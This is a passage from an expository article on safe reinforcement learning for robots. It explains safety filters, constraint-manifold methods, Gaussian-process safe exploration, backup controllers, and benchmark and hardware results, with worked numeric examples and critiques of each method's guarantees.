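With $\alpha=0.1$ and steps of 0.1 seconds, the robot may close at most 10% of the gap per step. At 2 m from the wall, that is 0.2 m. The 3 m/s requested by the policy would move the robot 0.3 m, so the filter cuts the speed to 2 m/s. At the next step the gap is 1.8 m and the highest permitted speed is 1.8 m/s. After one second the robot is 0.7 m from the wall, and in theory it never reaches it. A request for 1 m/s passes unchanged until the robot is 1 m away.

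On a robot with many joints, the filter searches for the permitted command closest to the requested one. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, note that this usually means solving a constrained optimisation problem, such as a quadratic program, or substituting a predefined backup action.

The filter can fail if sensor readings arrive late. The table below compares a robot that uses current readings with one whose readings are half a second old. Both start at rest, 2 m from the wall, and request 3 m/s throughout.

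| Time | Distance with current readings | Distance with readings 0.5 s old |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.00 m | 2.00 m |
| 0.5 s | 1.18 m | 1.00 m |
| 1.0 s | 0.70 m | 0.20 m |
| 1.2 s | 0.56 m | 0.02 m |
| 1.3 s | 0.51 m | collision at about 0.6 m/s |

With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the robot would still stop short of the wall. A designer who knows about the half-second delay can compensate by lowering $\alpha$ to 0.05, which makes the robot approach more slowly. A constant error in the measured distance does less harm here. If the sensor reads 10 cm too far, the robot touches the wall after about three seconds, at roughly 0.1 m/s.

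The example also assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. Real motors usually set the acceleration, which has no immediate effect on how fast the gap is closing. Liu and colleagues show that a limit on position alone fails for such a system, so they add speed to the constraint. For the wall, the new rule could be that the robot's speed in metres per second never exceeds its distance from the wall in metres. A robot 2 m away and approaching at 2 m/s must then brake at 2 m/s² to keep to the rule. If it can brake at only 1 m/s², it has no permitted action.

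### Moving along the constraint

ATACOM (Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold) redefines the policy's commands so that every output of the policy is safe, rather than correcting them as a filter does. Liu and colleagues write each limit as $k(s)\le 0$ and add a slack variable $\mu\ge 0$ so that $k(s)+\mu=0$. The slack measures the room left before the limit, which for the robot and the wall is the distance between them. All pairs of state and slack that satisfy the equation form a surface, the constraint manifold, and the robot is safe as long as it stays on that surface.

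At each step, ATACOM computes the directions that run along the surface from the current point. The policy chooses how far to move in each of these directions, and the method converts its choice into a command:

$$\begin{bmatrix}u_s\\u_\mu\end{bmatrix}=-J^{\dagger}\psi-\lambda J^{\dagger}c+B\,u$$

Here $u$ is the policy's output, $u_s$ is the command to the robot, and $u_\mu$ controls the slack. The columns of $B$ are the directions along the surface. The term with $\psi$ cancels any drift towards the limit that would occur without a command. The term with $c=k(s)+\mu$ pulls the system back if it has left the surface, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull. $J^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the matrix that describes how commands change $c$.

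The slack can change only at a rate that falls to zero as the slack runs out, so the directions bend near a limit. In a simple version of the wall example, an output of full speed ahead moves the robot at 0.89 m/s when it is 2 m from the wall, 0.45 m/s at 50 cm, 0.10 m/s at 10 cm, and not at all at the wall.

With ATACOM, the learner can explore with random outputs and use any reinforcement learning algorithm. The method doesn't need a safe starting policy or a backup, and it avoids the optimisation problem that many filters solve at each step. Liu and colleagues also used it to continue training a policy on a real air-hockey robot.

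The designer has to know the robot's dynamics and state every constraint as a smooth function. With disturbances, the theorem guarantees only that violations stay within a bound. If something pushes the robot towards the wall at up to 5 cm/s and $\lambda$ is 10 per second, the robot can end up about 5 mm past the limit. A larger $\lambda$ tightens the bound but requires stronger corrections from the motors.

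The method can also fail to find a safe command. Its guarantee requires that the number of limits active at once not exceed the number of independent commands. A robot that moves on a floor has two such commands, so the guarantee holds in a corner between two walls but fails if a person also stands right behind the robot. Even when the condition is met, the necessary command may exceed what the motors can deliver.

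A robot that starts outside the safe region may get stuck there. Liu and colleagues give the example of a robot on a line that has to stay at least 1 m from a point. If it starts on that point, the correction term is zero because neither direction is better.

Moving obstacles make the task harder because the robot doesn't control them. ATACOM treats an approaching obstacle's motion as drift and moves the robot out of the way, which requires an estimate of the obstacle's velocity. Liu and colleagues switch this compensation off when the obstacle moves away, because otherwise the robot would follow it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) represents complicated shapes, including people, with a neural network that estimates the distance to the nearest surface. An error in that estimate shifts the limit that the robot is kept within.

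A designer who doesn't know the constraint in advance may want the system to learn it. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the original ATACOM fails in this case because each change to the learned constraint changes the directions along the surface. The same policy output then produces a different movement, which makes earlier experience misleading. The paper modifies the learning algorithm to deal with this. During training, however, the robot's safety is still limited by the accuracy of the constraint it has learned so far.

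### Growing a region believed safe

If the designer has no reliable equations, the system can learn a model from its own data, provided it starts somewhere safe and its behaviour changes gradually. Several methods use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an error bar for every input. The error bars are narrow near past measurements and wide elsewhere.

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, applies this idea to choosing settings one trial at a time. Suppose a drone's controller has a single setting, the gain. At a gain of 1.0, the drone stays 0.6 m from the nearest obstacle, and the designer knows this clearance changes by at most 2 m per unit of gain. Any gain from 0.7 to 1.3 is then safe to try. The drone tries 1.3 and measures a clearance of 0.5 m, which extends the safe range to 1.55. SafeOpt chooses trials that might either give the best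 performance or extend the range. Because measurements are noisy, it uses the low end of the error bar rather than the measured value.

If the clearance could in fact change by 4 m per unit, the drone might already have hit the obstacle at 1.3. Even with the right figure, SafeOpt cannot get past a range of unsafe gains to reach safe ones beyond it. If gains between 1.6 and 1.8 cause a crash and the best gain is 2.0, SafeOpt will never find it.

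Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) write in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that this line of work has succeeded on real systems, but that it handles only a few parameters and typically ignores how one state leads to the next.

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp et al., 2017) extended the approach to systems with changing states. For example, if a motor has to balance a pendulum upright, the designer provides a policy that recovers the pendulum from small tilts. The method estimates the policy's region of attraction, which is the set of states from which the policy brings the system back. It uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that has to fall at every step. If the function falls throughout a region bounded by one of its values, even under the least favourable model within the error bars, the pendulum cannot leave that region.

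The method then selects a state and an action that will provide useful information without taking the pendulum outside the region. It updates the Gaussian process with the result and looks for the policy with the largest region of attraction. As the error bars shrink, the region usually grows. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that the estimated region always lies inside the true one, as long as the model's error bars are valid. Wendl and colleagues object that the method divides the state space into a grid and needs someone to reset the system by hand at every time step. Liu and colleagues add that it remains difficult even to get a high-dimensional robot safely to the state chosen for the next measurement.

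### Smoothness and "high probability"

These methods rely on smoothness assumptions, two of which Wendl and colleagues take from Berkenkamp and colleagues. First, the dynamics, reward and cost must be Lipschitz continuous with known constants, which means that a change in state or action changes each of them by at most a known multiple of its size. Second, the dynamics must belong to a class of functions defined by the Gaussian process's kernel, the formula for how strongly a measurement at one point informs the prediction at another. The designer must also know an upper bound $B$ on the dynamics' norm, which measures how irregular a function in that class is.

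Vignola and colleagues apply the same kind of bound to the difference between the true system and the designer's initial model. If the noise is also Gaussian, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true dynamics $f^*$ satisfy

$$|\mu_n(z)-f^*(z)|\le\beta_n\,\sigma_n(z)\quad\text{for every input } z \text{ and every episode } n$$

Here $\mu_n$ is the prediction and $\sigma_n$ the model's standard deviation. For a system with one state variable, the multiplier is

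$$\beta_n=B+\sqrt{2\big(\Gamma_n+1+\ln(1/\delta)\big)}$$

where $\Gamma_n$ measures the most that the data collected by then could reveal about the system.

If $\delta$ is 0.05, all the error bars stay correct throughout training in at least 95% of runs. In the remaining 5%, the theorem guarantees nothing, and a fatal error could occur on the first day. Across 1,000 robots that each learn separately, up to 50 such failures would be consistent with the guarantee.

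With $B=1$ and $\Gamma_n=10$, reducing $\delta$ from 5% to 0.1% widens the error bars by only 11%, and raising $B$ from 1 to 2 widens them by 16%. A cautious designer can accept both increases, but still has to choose a value for $B$, and the stated probability does not include the chance that this value is wrong. Data from a smooth part of the state space can't confirm that it is right. A robot that has driven only on dry concrete has no measurements of the ice patch ahead, where its grip changes within a few centimetres.

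### Checking a policy against sampled models

Ideally, a program checks a policy's safety against the worst model that still fits the data. Vignola and colleagues note that finding that model is generally intractable, and that earlier methods used rules of thumb or pessimistic penalties instead. Their method draws $M$ random models from the Gaussian process and accepts a policy only if it stays within the limit by some margin under all of them. After each episode, it adjusts any model that the new data contradict.

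For the guarantee, at least one sampled model has to be within a distance $\zeta$ of the real system everywhere. With $d_x$ state variables, this holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$M\ \ge\ \frac{\log\delta}{\log\!\big(1-e^{-d_x(B^2/2+\phi(\zeta))}\big)}$$

where $\phi(\zeta)$ grows as $\zeta$ shrinks. With $\delta=0.05$, $B=2$ and $\phi(\zeta)=3$, one state variable requires about 440 models, and four require about 1.5 billion. The extra room under the limit also grows with the square of the episode length. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large and report that far fewer models were enough in practice. A system that uses fewer models has experimental evidence for its safety, but the theorem no longer covers it.

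The method also requires each new policy to visit situations where the model is still uncertain. If the policy with the highest predicted reward already does so, the requirement has no effect. When no safe policy can meet it, little is left to learn within the region the method can reach, and exploration ends. Like SafeOpt, the method may miss a better policy on the far side of an unsafe gap.

The safety guarantee limits the expected cost of each episode, so the actual cost of a single episode can exceed the limit. In a test on a remote-controlled race car, the cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and any limit above zero would allow a light touch. The method also needs at least one policy that is safe under every initial model, and someone has to reset the system between episodes. Vignola and colleagues leave to future work limits that apply at every state and learning without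 resets.

### Starting from a policy known to be safe

Another group of theorems doesn't assume smoothness, but applies only to systems with finitely many states and actions. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) give the learner a policy whose expected cost is below the limit. They suggest that a conservative rule-based controller could serve as this policy for a self-driving car. Their paper concerns tasks with several competing objectives, but the safety mechanism is the same for a single objective.

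Before each episode, the algorithm computes a promising new policy and an upper bound on its expected cost, given the data so far. If the bound is within the limit, the system runs the new policy. Otherwise it chooses at random between the new policy and the safe one. With one constraint, the probability of choosing the safe policy is

$$\psi=\frac{\bar C-\tau}{\bar C-\gamma}$$

where $\bar C$ is the upper bound for the new policy, $\tau$ is the limit and $\gamma$ is the cost of the safe policy. Suppose an episode can cost at most 10, the limit is 2, the safe policy costs 1 and the new policy might cost 6. The system then runs the safe policy with probability 0.8, which gives an expected cost of at most $0.8\times1+0.2\times6=2$. As the data improve and the bound falls to 3, the probability drops to 0.5.

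Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the system executes during learning has zero violation. Violation here is measured by expected cost, averaged over the random choice of policy. If the system chooses the new policy, it follows it for the whole episode, even though that episode's expected cost may be three times the limit. In the first episode, the new policy picks actions uniformly at random. With the numbers above, an insulin pump would have a one-in-nine chance of giving random doses for the whole first day, and this would still qualify as zero violation under the theorem.

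The paper also has a "stepwise" version, in which each constraint limits the expected cost at a single time step. If a crash costs 1 and the limit is 0.01, the constraint allows up to a 1% chance of crashing at that step, while a hard constraint would allow no chance at all.

If the designer knows a safe policy but not its cost, the algorithm must first run that policy repeatedly to measure the cost. In the example above, with one constraint, 100,000 planned episodes and $\delta=0.05$, this phase takes at most about 12,700 episodes. Halving the margin between the safe policy's cost and the limit makes the phase four times as long. The constraint holds throughout the phase because the algorithm runs only the safe policy.

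If the designer knows only that some safe policy exists, the system has to find one by trial and error. Li and colleagues call this the estimation phase. The system may break the limit during this phase. Afterwards, with high probability, every policy it executes is safe in expectation. The total violation over all of training is at most $d\,t_s$, where $t_s$ is the number of episodes in the estimation phase and $d$ is the highest cost an episode can have.

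Li and colleagues call this total constant because it doesn't grow with further training, but it may still be very large. No episode can exceed the limit by more than $d$, so the bound allows the worst possible violation in every episode of the estimation phase and restricts only how long the phase lasts. For episodes of 10 steps, 100 states, 5 actions and a margin of 1, the paper estimates how many training episodes would be sufficient, and the main term of that estimate is 500 million, before constants and logarithms. The phase may end much sooner, but a designer can't count on that.

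Like the zero-gap theorem, all versions require a policy whose cost is strictly below the limit, which rules out a limit of zero. A small margin also slows learning. In the main theorem, part of the error in the final policy is proportional to $d^2/(\tau-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 in the example and would be 10,000 with a margin of 0.1.

### Backup controllers

Li and colleagues' algorithm chooses a policy at the start of an episode and cannot switch policies before the episode ends. A backup controller can take over at any step, so the designer needs a rule for when it should.

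SOOPER, an algorithm by Wendl and colleagues, tracks each episode's cost against a limit. Before each action, it forecasts the cost of taking that action and letting the backup policy handle everything afterwards, then adds a penalty for every step at which the model is uncertain. If the cost so far, the forecast and the penalty together reach the limit, the backup acts instead. Suppose the limit is 10, the cost so far is 6, the forecast is 2 and the penalty is 1.5. The total is 9.5, so the learner may act. At the next step, the cost so far is 6.5, the forecast is still 2 and the penalty has risen to 1.8. The total is 10.3, so the backup takes over.

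The learner trains inside its own model of the system, where it can try unsafe actions without harm. A simulated episode ends whenever the backup would take over, and the learner then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the backup would have earned. This rewards the learner for avoiding the backup when it can safely do better. The backup can come from recorded data or a simulator, so offline learning and sim-to-real transfer can help with learning on the real system.

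Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. They discount costs over time, so the discount factor has to suit the length of the task. With a factor of 0.99, a crash at step 500 counts for less than 1% of its full cost.

The theorem also requires the backup to stay within the limit under every model the designer considers plausible. The learner can take the system into states the backup would have avoided, and the designer may have no data on how the backup performs there. The surcharge is meant to cover this, but the theoretical value is very high. It is about 18,000 per unit of uncertainty with a discount factor of 0.99, four state variables, noise of 0.1, a maximum cost of 1 and a $\beta$ of 6. Vignola and colleagues criticise this kind of method as excessively conservative. A smaller surcharge lets the learner explore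 more, but the proof no longer applies.

A backup can also fail because it takes control too late. SOOPER checks each action before the system carries it out, but if the backup needs another half second to take control, the forecast has to cover that half second too. With a human supervisor, it also has to cover the time the person takes to notice the problem.

The simplest backup is an emergency stop. Wendl and colleagues criticise an earlier method for assuming a stop that can, in effect, halt time in any state. A slow factory arm nearly meets this assumption, because it can usually stop within a few centimetres and stay there. A car on a motorway needs many metres to stop and may be hit from behind, and an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land.

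## Simulation experiments comparing penalties, constraints and safety filters

The guarantees in the last two sections rest on assumptions that neural networks and complicated machines rarely meet exactly. Researchers use simulators to test how the methods perform when those assumptions don't fully hold. Because simulated crashes do no damage, they can train an unsafe policy to the end and count every violation. They can also repeat a training run with different random seeds to see how much the results vary by chance, or remove only the safety filter to measure its effect, which would be dangerous with a real car.

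A simulation experiment counts only the constraint violations that its simulator can produce. If the simulated patients never exercise, an insulin policy can avoid low blood sugar throughout the simulation and still cause it in a real patient who goes for a run. Repeating the simulation makes the count more precise but can't reveal that exercise is missing from the model.

### Safety Gym

In 2019 Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks for comparing methods that learn under constraints. Its 18 constrained tasks combine three robots (a point that turns and drives, a wheeled car and a four-legged walker), three jobs (reaching a spot, pressing a button and pushing a box) and two densities of hazards. The hazards include fragile blocks, moving objects and off-limits circles on the floor. Their positions change every episode, so the robot can't memorise a route.

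An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to the episode's cost. A step inside a circle, which offers no physical resistance, adds as much as a step in contact with a moving object. Ray and colleagues say that practical robotics problems inspired the tasks, but they don't claim that the tasks simulate those problems exactly.

They set a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode, on average, and trained each algorithm three times on every task. PPO, a common learning algorithm, did not account for unsafe steps. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian combined PPO and a related algorithm, TRPO, with the self-adjusting penalty described earlier. At each update, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) looks for the best policy that is close to the current one and is expected to stay within the limit. It aims to satisfy the constraint throughout training and does not carry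 a multiplier over from one update to the next.

The table shows averages over the 18 tasks, as fractions of PPO's result, so PPO itself would score 1 in every column.

| Method | Cost rate over training | Excess cost of the final policy | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.646 | 0.593 | 0.784 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.265 | 0.018 | 0.331 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.245 | 0.026 | 0.24 |

The excess is the cost above the limit of 25. If PPO's final policy takes 100 unsafe steps per episode on a task, a score of 0.593 corresponds to about 69 unsafe steps and a score of 0.026 to about 27.

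CPO did worst of the three constrained methods on safety, although it is designed to keep every intermediate policy within the limit. Its cost rate during training was 2.6 times that of PPO-Lagrangian. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors and note that it contradicts the 2017 paper that introduced CPO, whose first author, Joshua Achiam, also worked on Safety Gym. They left out the 2017 system's learned predictor of failures. They also tuned every algorithm by hand, and they caution that the scores don't show the best each algorithm can do.

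The Lagrangian methods stayed close to the limit but lost most of the return. On the six tasks with the walking robot, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.0 and an excess cost of only 0.021. PPO had learned to walk on the same tasks, so the robot was capable of it. A robot can therefore have a low violation score even if it has learned almost nothing.

### Counting violations during training

PPO-Lagrangian's final policy had only 2.6% of PPO's excess cost, but its cost rate over the whole of training was 24.5% of PPO's. The cost rate is the total cost divided by the number of training steps, so it also includes violations that happened before the final policy was reached. For an insulin pump that learns while treating a patient, these would include the early nights of low blood sugar.

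A relative cost rate of 24.5% doesn't show whether training stayed within the limit, because it is measured relative to PPO. It means about 25 unsafe steps an episode, right at the limit, on a task where PPO averages 100 during training, but 49, about twice the limit, where PPO averages 200.

Even a run exactly at the limit contains many violations. The point and car robots trained for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes, so a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode allows 250,000 in total. The walking robot trained ten times as long, which allows 2.5 million. By the benchmark's standard, such a run approximately satisfies the constraint throughout training, but no real robot would survive that many unsafe steps if each were a collision.

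Ray and colleagues chose a cost rate rather than a total so that researchers could compare runs of different lengths. They counted all costs, including those within the limit, because equal costs usually mean equal risk. They conceded that a very long run can have a low rate despite a dangerous start, and that a run whose cost swings wildly can have the same rate as a steady one. They also expected algorithms like PPO to reduce the rate only so far, because an algorithm that learns only from fresh experience has to keep having unsafe events to learn about them.

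A rate also doesn't show how violations cluster. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) proposes measuring the expected maximum number of consecutive cost steps, which is the expected length of the longest run of unsafe steps. For the insulin pump, 36 low readings in a row mean a three-hour low and a longest run of 36. If the 36 readings are single dips scattered over two weeks, the total is the same but the longest run is 1. The measure therefore detects prolonged lows that a limit on the average allows.

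A limit on average cost would work less well for a car, since a fatal collision may last a single step and the size of the cost matters more than its duration. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) adds up the excess over the limit at each step and doesn't let steps below the limit offset those above it. Suppose the limit is 1 per step, and one step costs 6 while the next nine cost 0.4 each. The average is 0.96, which is below the limit, but the step-wise violation is 5.

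### Tasks that allow no violations

Wagner and colleagues later compared their method, SB-TRPO, with ten existing methods on seven tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Safety Gym. SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve a fixed share of the available cost reduction. They applied a stricter standard than earlier experiments by setting the cost limit to zero for every method that needed one. Each method trained for 20 million steps with five random seeds.

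They report the share of episodes without violations and a "safe reward", which counts the return of any episode with a violation as zero. The table gives results for a car that has to reach a series of goals among many hazards.

| Method | Episodes without a violation | Safe reward | Unsafe steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 66% | 1.4 | 18 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 45% | 1.2 | 54 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 75% | 0.23 | 16 |
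| CPO | 82% | −0.73 | 13 |
| C-TRPO | 89% | −1.9 | 8.5 |

SB-TRPO averaged 18 unsafe steps per episode, which would meet the usual limit of 25, but a third of its episodes contained a violation. Those episodes must have averaged about 53 unsafe steps each. These measured results show the same weakness of an average limit as the insulin example.

CPO and its variant C-TRPO had more clean episodes, but their rewards were negative. The car is rewarded for getting closer to the goal, so negative rewards suggest that it tended to move away. An 89% safety score achieved this way is of little use to a developer who needs a working robot.

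Wagner and colleagues explain CPO's behaviour with a small example, which can be pictured as a robot that can enter a room containing a vase. Turning carefully there earns the reward, and turning carelessly breaks the vase. The robot starts out turning at random, so the quickest way to reduce its cost is to stay out of the room. When CPO finds no nearby policy that meets the cost limit, it ignores the reward and reduces the cost as fast as it can. They show that the robot then never enters the room more often than it did at the start. If it began by entering on 10% of tries, it can never earn more than 10% of the available reward. SB-TRPO aims for only 75% of the largest possible cost reduction, which gives the robot some chance to learn the careful turn.

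On a task where a car drives in circles, CPO's updates were mostly at right angles to the direction that would raise the reward, or pointed away from it. SB-TRPO's updates were mostly 60 to 70 degrees from that direction, close enough to make progress.

On the easier tasks, SB-TRPO nearly met the zero limit. It had 99% clean episodes when driving in circles and 98% with a swimming robot that had to respect a speed limit. With a hopping robot, its share of clean episodes rounds to 100%, and CPO did as well with a similar reward. On the four pushing and goal-reaching tasks, SB-TRPO had 66% to 79% clean episodes. Wagner and colleagues suspect that rare cost signals and noisy estimates limit all the methods, which fits the earlier argument about accidents too rare to learn from. All these figures describe behaviour at the end of training.

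### Training with a filter and then removing it

None of these methods blocks an unsafe action before the robot carries it out. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of a filter that does this during training, and whether the robot still needs the filter afterwards.

Their main test uses a simulated robot that crosses a walled area with randomly placed obstacles to reach a goal. The filter is a control barrier function, as in the earlier wall example. For example, a robot 1 m from a wall might be limited to approaching it at 1 m/s. If the policy requests 3 m/s towards the wall and 1 m/s along it, the filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 1 m/s and leaves the speed along it unchanged.

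The ordinary reward already contained a small penalty for collisions. Some versions of the training added a further penalty based on what the policy requested, whether or not the filter stepped in:

$$r_{\text{cbf}}=\min\big(\nabla h^{\top}v+\alpha h,\;0\big)+\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert v-v_{\text{safe}}\rVert^{2}}{\sigma^{2}}\Big)-1$$

Here $v$ is the requested velocity, $v_{\text{safe}}$ is the velocity after filtering, $h$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle, and $\sigma$, which was 0.5 in the experiment, sets how quickly the second part grows. For the robot 1 m from the wall, a request for 3 m/s straight ahead gives −3, and a request for 1.2 m/s gives about −0.35. Yang and colleagues multiplied these values by 100. The policy learns how far its request was from a safe one even on trips where nothing goes wrong.

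They trained four versions and tested each on 1,000 random layouts. A test counts as a success if the robot reaches the goal.

| Training | Success with the filter on | Success without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward only | not tested | 51.4% |
| Extra penalty | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and extra penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy that trained with the filter alone came to depend on it. Without the filter, it did worse than the policy whose only safety training was the ordinary collision penalty. A likely reason is that the filter had prevented collisions the policy could have learned from. A policy that heads straight for the goal scores well as long as the filter steers it around the obstacles. A developer who plans to remove such a filter after training would do better to train without it.

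Adding the extra penalty fixed most of this. But the penalty alone did almost as well in the final test, and the gap of 0.8 points is smaller than the standard error of about 1.2 points. When Yang and colleagues randomly disturbed the robot's motion, the combination led more clearly, by 91.7% to 87.6%. This lead is about three standard errors, but that calculation only accounts for random variation in the test layouts, not in training.

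The filter had a larger effect on training. Yang and colleagues report that both versions with a filter avoided violations while learning and also learned faster. In a simulator, faster learning is convenient but avoiding crashes has no value in itself, whereas on a real robot it would be the main reason to use a filter. A well-designed penalty gave nearly the same result for a policy trained in a simulator and then frozen, but learning on the real machine would need the filter from the start.

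Removing the filter still raised the combination's failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. Yang and colleagues say the policy internalised the constraint, but these results only partly support that.

They nevertheless ran their humanoid robot, a Unitree G1, without a filter because, they said, noisy position estimates make filters hard to use on real hardware. They trained the policy in 4,096 parallel simulations and transferred it to the robot without further learning. When told to walk into an obstacle, the robot slowed or turned to avoid it. It also climbed stairs indoors and outdoors, including 30 cm steps on which a policy without the safety terms stumbled.

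These runs show that the transfer can work, but Yang and colleagues give no success rate for them, so it is unclear whether removing the filter lowered success as much as it did in simulation. The stair-climbing reward also had changes unrelated to the filter, such as a new target for how high the feet should lift, and these may partly explain the better climbing. No exploration took place on the robot, so the experiment doesn't show how well the same filter would protect a humanoid that learns on real stairs.

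### Adding a filter only after training

A developer could also let the policy learn without restrictions and add the filter at the end. Olukola and Rahimi (2026) tested this in *MC-CPO* with simulated tutoring, where the program chooses what a student does next. They want to prevent activities that keep the student busy without teaching anything. Their own method blocks lessons whose prerequisites the student hasn't mastered and uses self-adjusting penalties for the other limits.

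In the smallest test, the program makes a single choice. An entertaining activity earns 1 point but breaks the constraint, and a lesson earns 0.6. Each method trained for 20,000 episodes with ten random seeds. The unconstrained program ended up choosing the entertaining activity 99.9% of the time. Another program trained in exactly the same way and had a filter added afterwards, so it broke the constraint just as often during training, and the filter would not have protected any real students who took part.

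The filter then reduced the return to almost zero, while MC-CPO learned to give the lesson and reached a return of 0.6. MC-CPO broke the constraint in only 0.07% of its last 1,000 episodes, although it too had violations early in training, before its multiplier had risen.

The drop to zero occurred because this filter removed the entertaining activity without substituting the lesson. A filter that substituted the lesson would also have earned 0.6. Olukola and Rahimi prove that filtering after training can be strictly worse than learning under the constraint, but their condition on the filter seems to allow that substitution, so the theorem may cover fewer filters than it appears to. The finding about training holds either way, because a filter applied only after training can't prevent violations during it.

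MC-CPO's advantage was less clear in a longer test with five concepts to teach in order. It earned 3.5 points at the end, against 2.9 for the filter, but it still chose the entertaining activity 30% of the time, whereas the filter reduced this to zero. MC-CPO's rate also varied a great deal between runs.

Olukola and Rahimi then tested neural networks. The unconstrained, penalised and filtered programs all scored 34.64, with a spread of 0.37. The unconstrained and filtered programs had to match because both went through the same filter during evaluation, and the penalty had almost no effect on what the program learned. These tests therefore can't show whether a late filter is better or worse than none.

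The last tests simulated courses using records from two real tutoring platforms, and no student received a lesson from the program. For one platform, the unconstrained program's return and all its costs match those from the earlier invented course to every digit both tables give. Two different courses are unlikely to match this closely by chance, so those results need an independent check.

Modelling the right constraint is also hard. Olukola and Rahimi count a correct answer as a warning sign if the platform doesn't raise the student's mastery level. On Junyi Academy, a Taiwanese platform, 26.5% of the interactions they analysed fit this definition. Some of those students may have been practising something they already knew, or may have needed several correct answers to move up. A program could satisfy this constraint by cutting out useful revision.

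### Learning from safe demonstrations

Another way to avoid unsafe exploration is to learn only from examples that stay within the limits. *ActSafeGuard* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a policy trained on such examples also stays within them. The policy learned by imitation, copying demonstrations with no reward or exploration, rather than by reinforcement learning. The test is still relevant to offline reinforcement learning, where a developer might hope that training on safe records will produce a safe policy.

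The experiments used two large pretrained models that turn camera images and instructions into movements, fine-tuned on demonstrations for a simulated two-armed robot. Each joint's limits were its lowest and highest positions in the demonstrations, so every demonstration was safe by definition. The tests used the same kinds of scenes as the training.

| Model | Steps within position limits | Steps within position and speed limits | Tasks completed |
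|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 51% | 48% | 75% |
| Fast-WAM | 23% | 20% | 83% |

The model that completed more tasks also broke the limits more often, so a developer who looked only at task success would have picked the less safe model.

The percentages may make the behaviour look worse than it was. A step counts as safe only if all 12 arm joints are within their limits. If each joint stayed within its limits on 95% of steps, independently of the others, all 12 would do so on only 54%. The limits were also as tight as the demonstrations allowed, and a joint that goes slightly past its limit counts the same as one that swings into the table.

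ActSafeGuard adds a layer that makes violations of the stated limits impossible. The models start with a random movement and refine it through a series of small adjustments. During both training and use, the layer shortens any adjustment that would cross a limit so that it ends on the boundary. With the layer, every step stayed within the limits, and task success was 80% to 82% for π0.5 and 82% to 83% for Fast-WAM.

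A much simpler correction, cutting off any excess after the model had produced its movement, also kept movements within every limit. With this method π0.5 completed about 77% of its tasks, slightly more than without any limits, and Fast-WAM completed 80% to 82%. For these tasks, a filter added after training reduced performance only slightly, if at all, unlike the one in the small tutoring test.

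Whether the model learned from its corrections mattered more. In one version, Ma and colleagues kept the layer active in training but gave the model no learning signal about how much the layer had shortened its adjustments. Success fell from 98% to 3% on a shoe-placing task with position and speed limits, and from 97% to 95% on a task with an empty cup and only position limits. The CBF-RL policy trained with a filter but no penalty for triggering it similarly lacked feedback about its corrections, but its problems appeared only after the filter was removed.

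The layer can enforce only limits written as formulas. In these simulations, the limits covered the positions and speeds of the arm joints but not the grippers, so a robot could stay within all of them and still crush the cup.

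## Robots that learned on physical hardware

A real robot may break a part the first time it exceeds a joint limit, which a simulated robot can do thousands of times without damage. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024) surveyed projects with at least some success on real robots and found that learning in the real world was much rarer than training in simulation and running the finished policy on the robot unchanged.

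### Where robots do their learning

Tang and colleagues graded each project from level 0, tested only in simulation, to level 5, built into a commercial product. The more mature projects, at levels 3 and 4, often used policies trained in simulation and transferred to the robot without further training. This is clearest in four-legged walking, where the most mature research policies learned in simulation. ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics and other companies have reported using reinforcement learning in their walking controllers. Some researchers have trained four-legged robots directly on the hardware, even from scratch, but most of them tested the results only in limited laboratory conditions.

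The survey found almost no two-legged robots that learned on physical hardware. In the one exception, a small humanoid called NAO collected real data that its developers used to correct the simulator. Tang and colleagues suggest that such learning is rare because a two-legged robot that falls usually can't get up and start the next attempt by itself.

Some robot arms learned to grasp entirely from attempts on real hardware, although simulation was common there too, and several assembly policies trained directly on the arm, usually with the help of human demonstrations. Physical training suits arms better than walking robots because the forces between a plug and its socket are harder to simulate than walking on land, and because an arm bolted to a table stays upright after a failed attempt.

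Humanoids still mostly learn in simulation. *CBF-RL*, discussed in the previous section, trained its policy there, as did *Gait-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Phase Curriculum for Humanoid Locomotion* (2025), whose policy walked on a real Unitree G1 without fine-tuning. According to *STRIDE* (2026), training on the physical robot is difficult because humanoids need a lot of data and fall often while collecting it, and every fall wears the hardware and requires a reset.

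*STRIDE* tries to reduce both the data needed for training and the number of falls. Its reward needs only the robot's own motion sensor, so it could in principle run outside a laboratory. In simulation, two humanoid models learned to walk from 14 minutes of data, with 81% fewer falls than a version with softer joint control and no use of symmetry. About a fifth of that version's falls still remained, and this result involved no training on a real robot.

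*Robot Trains Robot* (2025) trained a humanoid on hardware, with a teacher robot that protected it, detected failures and reset it automatically. The teacher can't carry larger humanoids, which need protection most.

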